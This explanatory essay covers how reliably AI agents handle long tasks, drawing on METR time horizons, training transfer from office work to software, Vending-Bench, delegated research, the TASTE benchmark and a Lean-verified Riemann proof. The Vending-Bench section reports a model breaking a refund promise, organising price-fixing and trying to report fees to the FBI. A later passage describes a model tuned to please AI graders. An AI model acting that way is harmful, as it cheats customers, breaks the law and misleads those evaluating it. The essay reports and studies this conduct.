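The researchers also tested whether p, the accuracy per step, stays constant. To remove any need for planning, they gave models a dictionary that matched words with numbers. At each turn, the model looked up some words and added their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns, even when the smaller ones had been almost perfect on the first turn. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the history, models made more errors afterwards, including the larger ones.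 Letting a model reason before each answer largely removed this effect.

Checking changes the calculation. Suppose an agent checks every step, catches a share c of its errors, and redoes the step until the check finds nothing wrong. If the check never rejects correct work, the chance that a step ends up right is

p / (1 − c · (1 − p))

If each step has a 99% chance of success, checks that catch half of all errors raise the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to about 60%. Checks that catch 90% of errors raise it to 90%, about the same as making a tenth as many errors.

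Checking and retrying a step works only if the agent can undo its mistakes and has a real chance of getting the step right next time. An agent that misunderstands a task may approve its own error every time, and it can't take back a payment or an email.

### Measuring tasks in human time

The research organisation METR measures how long a task AI agents can handle. It times skilled professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a curve to each agent's results, which can be written as

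P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. If h were 40 hours and β were 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour ones. The horizon measures difficulty by human working time, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

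GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures had come from random slips at a constant rate, it should have succeeded about half the time on every one of these tasks. Its success therefore depended a great deal on what a task required, as well as on how long the task took.

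METR's older collection of tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, updates the collection with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

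The trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data and found that treating the human times differently changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve them.

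Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Horizons also vary greatly between domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for several kinds of coding, mathematics and science questions, though they were growing at similar rates. A model with a one-week horizon in programming may therefore not have one in other work. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In follow-up work, METR found that agents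 did substantially worse when people judged the quality of the whole result.

### From office work to software

Horizons could grow because developers train models in each domain separately, or because models learn habits in one domain, such as testing their work, that help in others. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of transfer in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data and would benefit if such data proved widely useful.

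Researchers trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model, on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, web research, calendars and other services. None of the tasks involved software engineering. Successful attempts typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use, and a program checked the final result against several criteria.

The untrained model rarely got far enough to earn a reward for completing a task, so the team first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful attempts at the office tasks by another model, Kimi K2.6. They then used reinforcement learning, with eight attempts per task and a reward equal to the share of criteria each attempt met.

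| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40 new office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with varied tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects) | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The 5.8-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro corresponds to about 42 of its 731 tasks. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, so it must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved. An imbalance that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The counts may not be exact, though, because the paper also lists 12 newly solved office tasks, while a score of 27.5% on 40 tasks means the model solved only 11 in total.

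Ritchie and colleagues compared the two models' attempts at 103 tasks that only the trained model had solved, and they describe improvements in four behaviours.

| Behaviour | The original model | The trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal formation: choosing the right next target | Calculated a conversion rate upside down and carried on after getting rates above 100% | Calculated it the right way up |
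| State construction: gathering and keeping the relevant facts | Discarded spreadsheet entries because they were formulas | Reopened the file to get the calculated values |
| Goal stability: keeping to the overall requirements | Broke a correct piece of code to satisfy an outdated test | Kept the correct code |
| Verification: checking that the work is really finished | Removed some functions without looking for code that still used them | Found that code, updated it and ran a check |

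These examples can't show how common the improvements were. The researchers chose cases where the trained model had succeeded and the original had failed, so nearly any comparison would favour the trained model. They also developed the four categories while reading the attempts.

Statistics from all 731 software tasks are better evidence of a change in the model's behavior. The share of attempts that included a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The share of retrieved information that the model had already seen fell from 22.5% to 14.3%, and the model's average patch shrank from 416 added lines to 112. The researchers found no comparable statistic for goal stability.

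The calculation with c would favour more testing, which is useful in both spreadsheets and software. The result fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of common elements, with habits of work as the shared element. The model probably didn't learn any programming from the office tasks. It already solved a fifth of SWE-Bench Pro, and the training may have helped it more reliably apply what it knew.

It is less clear which part of the training was responsible. The paper compares only the original model with the fully trained one, so the gain could have come from imitating Kimi K2.6. If Kimi had learned to test its work while training on software, the model could have picked up that habit from Kimi's attempts at office tasks. Its improvement on software would then have come partly from Kimi's software training. Testing a copy trained only by imitation would help to settle this.

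Ritchie and colleagues suspect that task length matters, but they did not test this by training a copy of the model on short office tasks. They also did not train a copy on the same amount of software work, so they could not compare office training with direct practice. All the results come from one training run on one model.

### Running a simulated business

Running a business is a long task made up of many small decisions. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models managed a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. They had to find products, order stock, set prices and collect the money. Each job was easy, but a run could last more than 20 million tokens.

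Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, while a person who did the task once finished with $844. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude wrongly believed a delivery had arrived, failed to restock, and decided to close the business. When the daily fees continued, it tried to report them to the FBI as a cybercrime. These breakdowns had no clear connection with when the model's memory filled up, so lack of memory probably wasn't the main cause. They look more like the effect Sinha and colleagues found, in which one mistake makes the next more likely.

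Later models stayed on course much better. In February 2026, Andon Labs, the company behind the test, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged about $8,000 after a simulated year in a second version of the test. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund and then chose not to pay it, and in a version with competing machines it organised price-fixing.

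Both tactics count as successes when measured by bank balance. A real owner would have to decide whether extra profit was worth cheating customers and breaking the law, but the test's designers had already settled that by choosing a single number to maximise, as in the trading trials. Vending-Bench therefore leaves the choice of actions open but fixes the measure of success.

### Research tasks that people hand over

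AI companies now give their own agents a lot of research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when researchers gave the company's agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 23% of them in March and 46% in October.

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing code for inference (running a trained model for its users). Both are parts of the same job at the same company, so even within AI research, skill at one task is a poor guide to skill at another.

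Automatic checking can't fully explain this difference. Agents usually failed at writing code that serves models, even though a developer can test whether such code runs quickly enough and gives correct outputs. Perhaps the task involves more interacting parts, or a standard that is harder to meet.

The 46% success rate covers only tasks that researchers had decided were worth doing and chose to delegate, so it doesn't measure success at research as a whole. Researchers presumably kept some tasks that they expected an agent to fail. They may also have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, in which case the rise from 23% would understate the progress.

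METR's November update included work that required more judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Choosing between research proposals

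*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement more directly by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 work out a question that could have prompted each of 93 human-written proposals. They added some questions of their own, and Claude then wrote new proposals in response.

For each question, four experienced safety researchers scored these proposals from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and gave scores at least two points apart.

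The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree on 77%, based on the scores of people who had not taken part in the same discussion. For 50 of the pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement on those pairs was 83%.

Each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way because there were so few pairs. Fable 5 was probably below the human level and may have been barely better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models at general agentic work.

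In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two models scored near chance and Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, a score a little under 50% could easily be bad luck. But Astra had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, and nothing in the rerun suggests that this skill carried over to judging research.

The test's format could explain part of the gap. On 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time. If those pairs belong to the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that this happened because, when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it. A researcher might prefer a proposal that strays from the question but is more likely to produce something useful.

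Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a similar weakness in everyday use. He writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it is what you would expect if training had mostly rewarded success on checkable tasks.

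### Is expert agreement the right standard?

Scoring agreement with experts assumes that the experts are right, but in TASTE they often disagreed with each other. Estimated agreement was only 53% before they held discussions. It rose to 68% for the confident judgements made afterwards, and to 77% once the researchers dropped the close calls. Some of the early disagreement arose only because one person had misread a proposal, but some was about whether a technique would work at all.

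The filtering makes the answers more consistent without making them more correct. If most safety researchers shared a mistaken belief about which methods were promising, they would confidently agree on wrong answers, and a model that answered correctly would lose points. A commenter in the *TASTE* discussion on the forum LessWrong also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

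Proposals can also be judged by what happens later. *TastyBench* tested whether models could predict which papers would gain citations fastest. Frontier models did badly, but the researchers suspected that citations were a flawed measure. A fashionable topic or famous authors can attract citations to a paper.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write proposals. It then compared more than 90,000 of these with papers published in those areas in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the general directions researchers would pursue, but much worse at turning them into the specific approaches researchers used.

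This avoids relying on a handful of judges, but it still measures agents against what human researchers chose. An agent that proposed a better experiment than any published one would score badly because its proposal was different. A matching paper also doesn't show that the idea worked, only that somebody thought it was worth trying.

The most convincing test would be to carry out a random sample of the proposals that experts preferred and another of those that models preferred, without telling the people doing the work who had picked them. Judges could then compare the results. This would be slow and expensive, and it would still depend on the judges' view of which results were valuable.

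Until somebody runs such a test, agreement with experts is a reasonable but limited measure. A low score shows that a model can't yet replace those experts in a way they would accept, but not that its choices would lead to worse research.

### Who chose what in the Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Finding the proof was a very long task with a goal that someone else had set.

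The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Without checking, if each line independently had a one-in-ten-million chance of containing a mistake, the whole proof would have had about an 18% chance of containing none. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so for logical errors c is effectively 1, and a failed attempt uses only time and computing. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that further computer checks confirmed both this proof and a later version of 76,000 lines.

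Alpöge and Claude did not have to establish that the problem was worth solving, because mathematicians had agreed on that for more than a century and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution since 2000. The goal was also exact, so anyone who accepted the formal statement of the hypothesis could recognise success, unlike a researcher choosing between two safety proposals.

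Who chose the approach is less clear. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge therefore supplied at least some of the judgement about what to try, but we can't tell from his remark whether Claude would have found the route alone. One way to find out would be to run the same model without guidance, and with guidance from people who had different ideas about the problem.

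Any long proof also requires smaller choices about what is worth doing, such as which intermediate result to attempt next. Because the goal was fixed, a model could judge an intermediate result by whether it helped to complete the proof, and try another if it didn't. A mathematician deciding which new question to study has no such test, and may wait decades to learn whether the choice was good.
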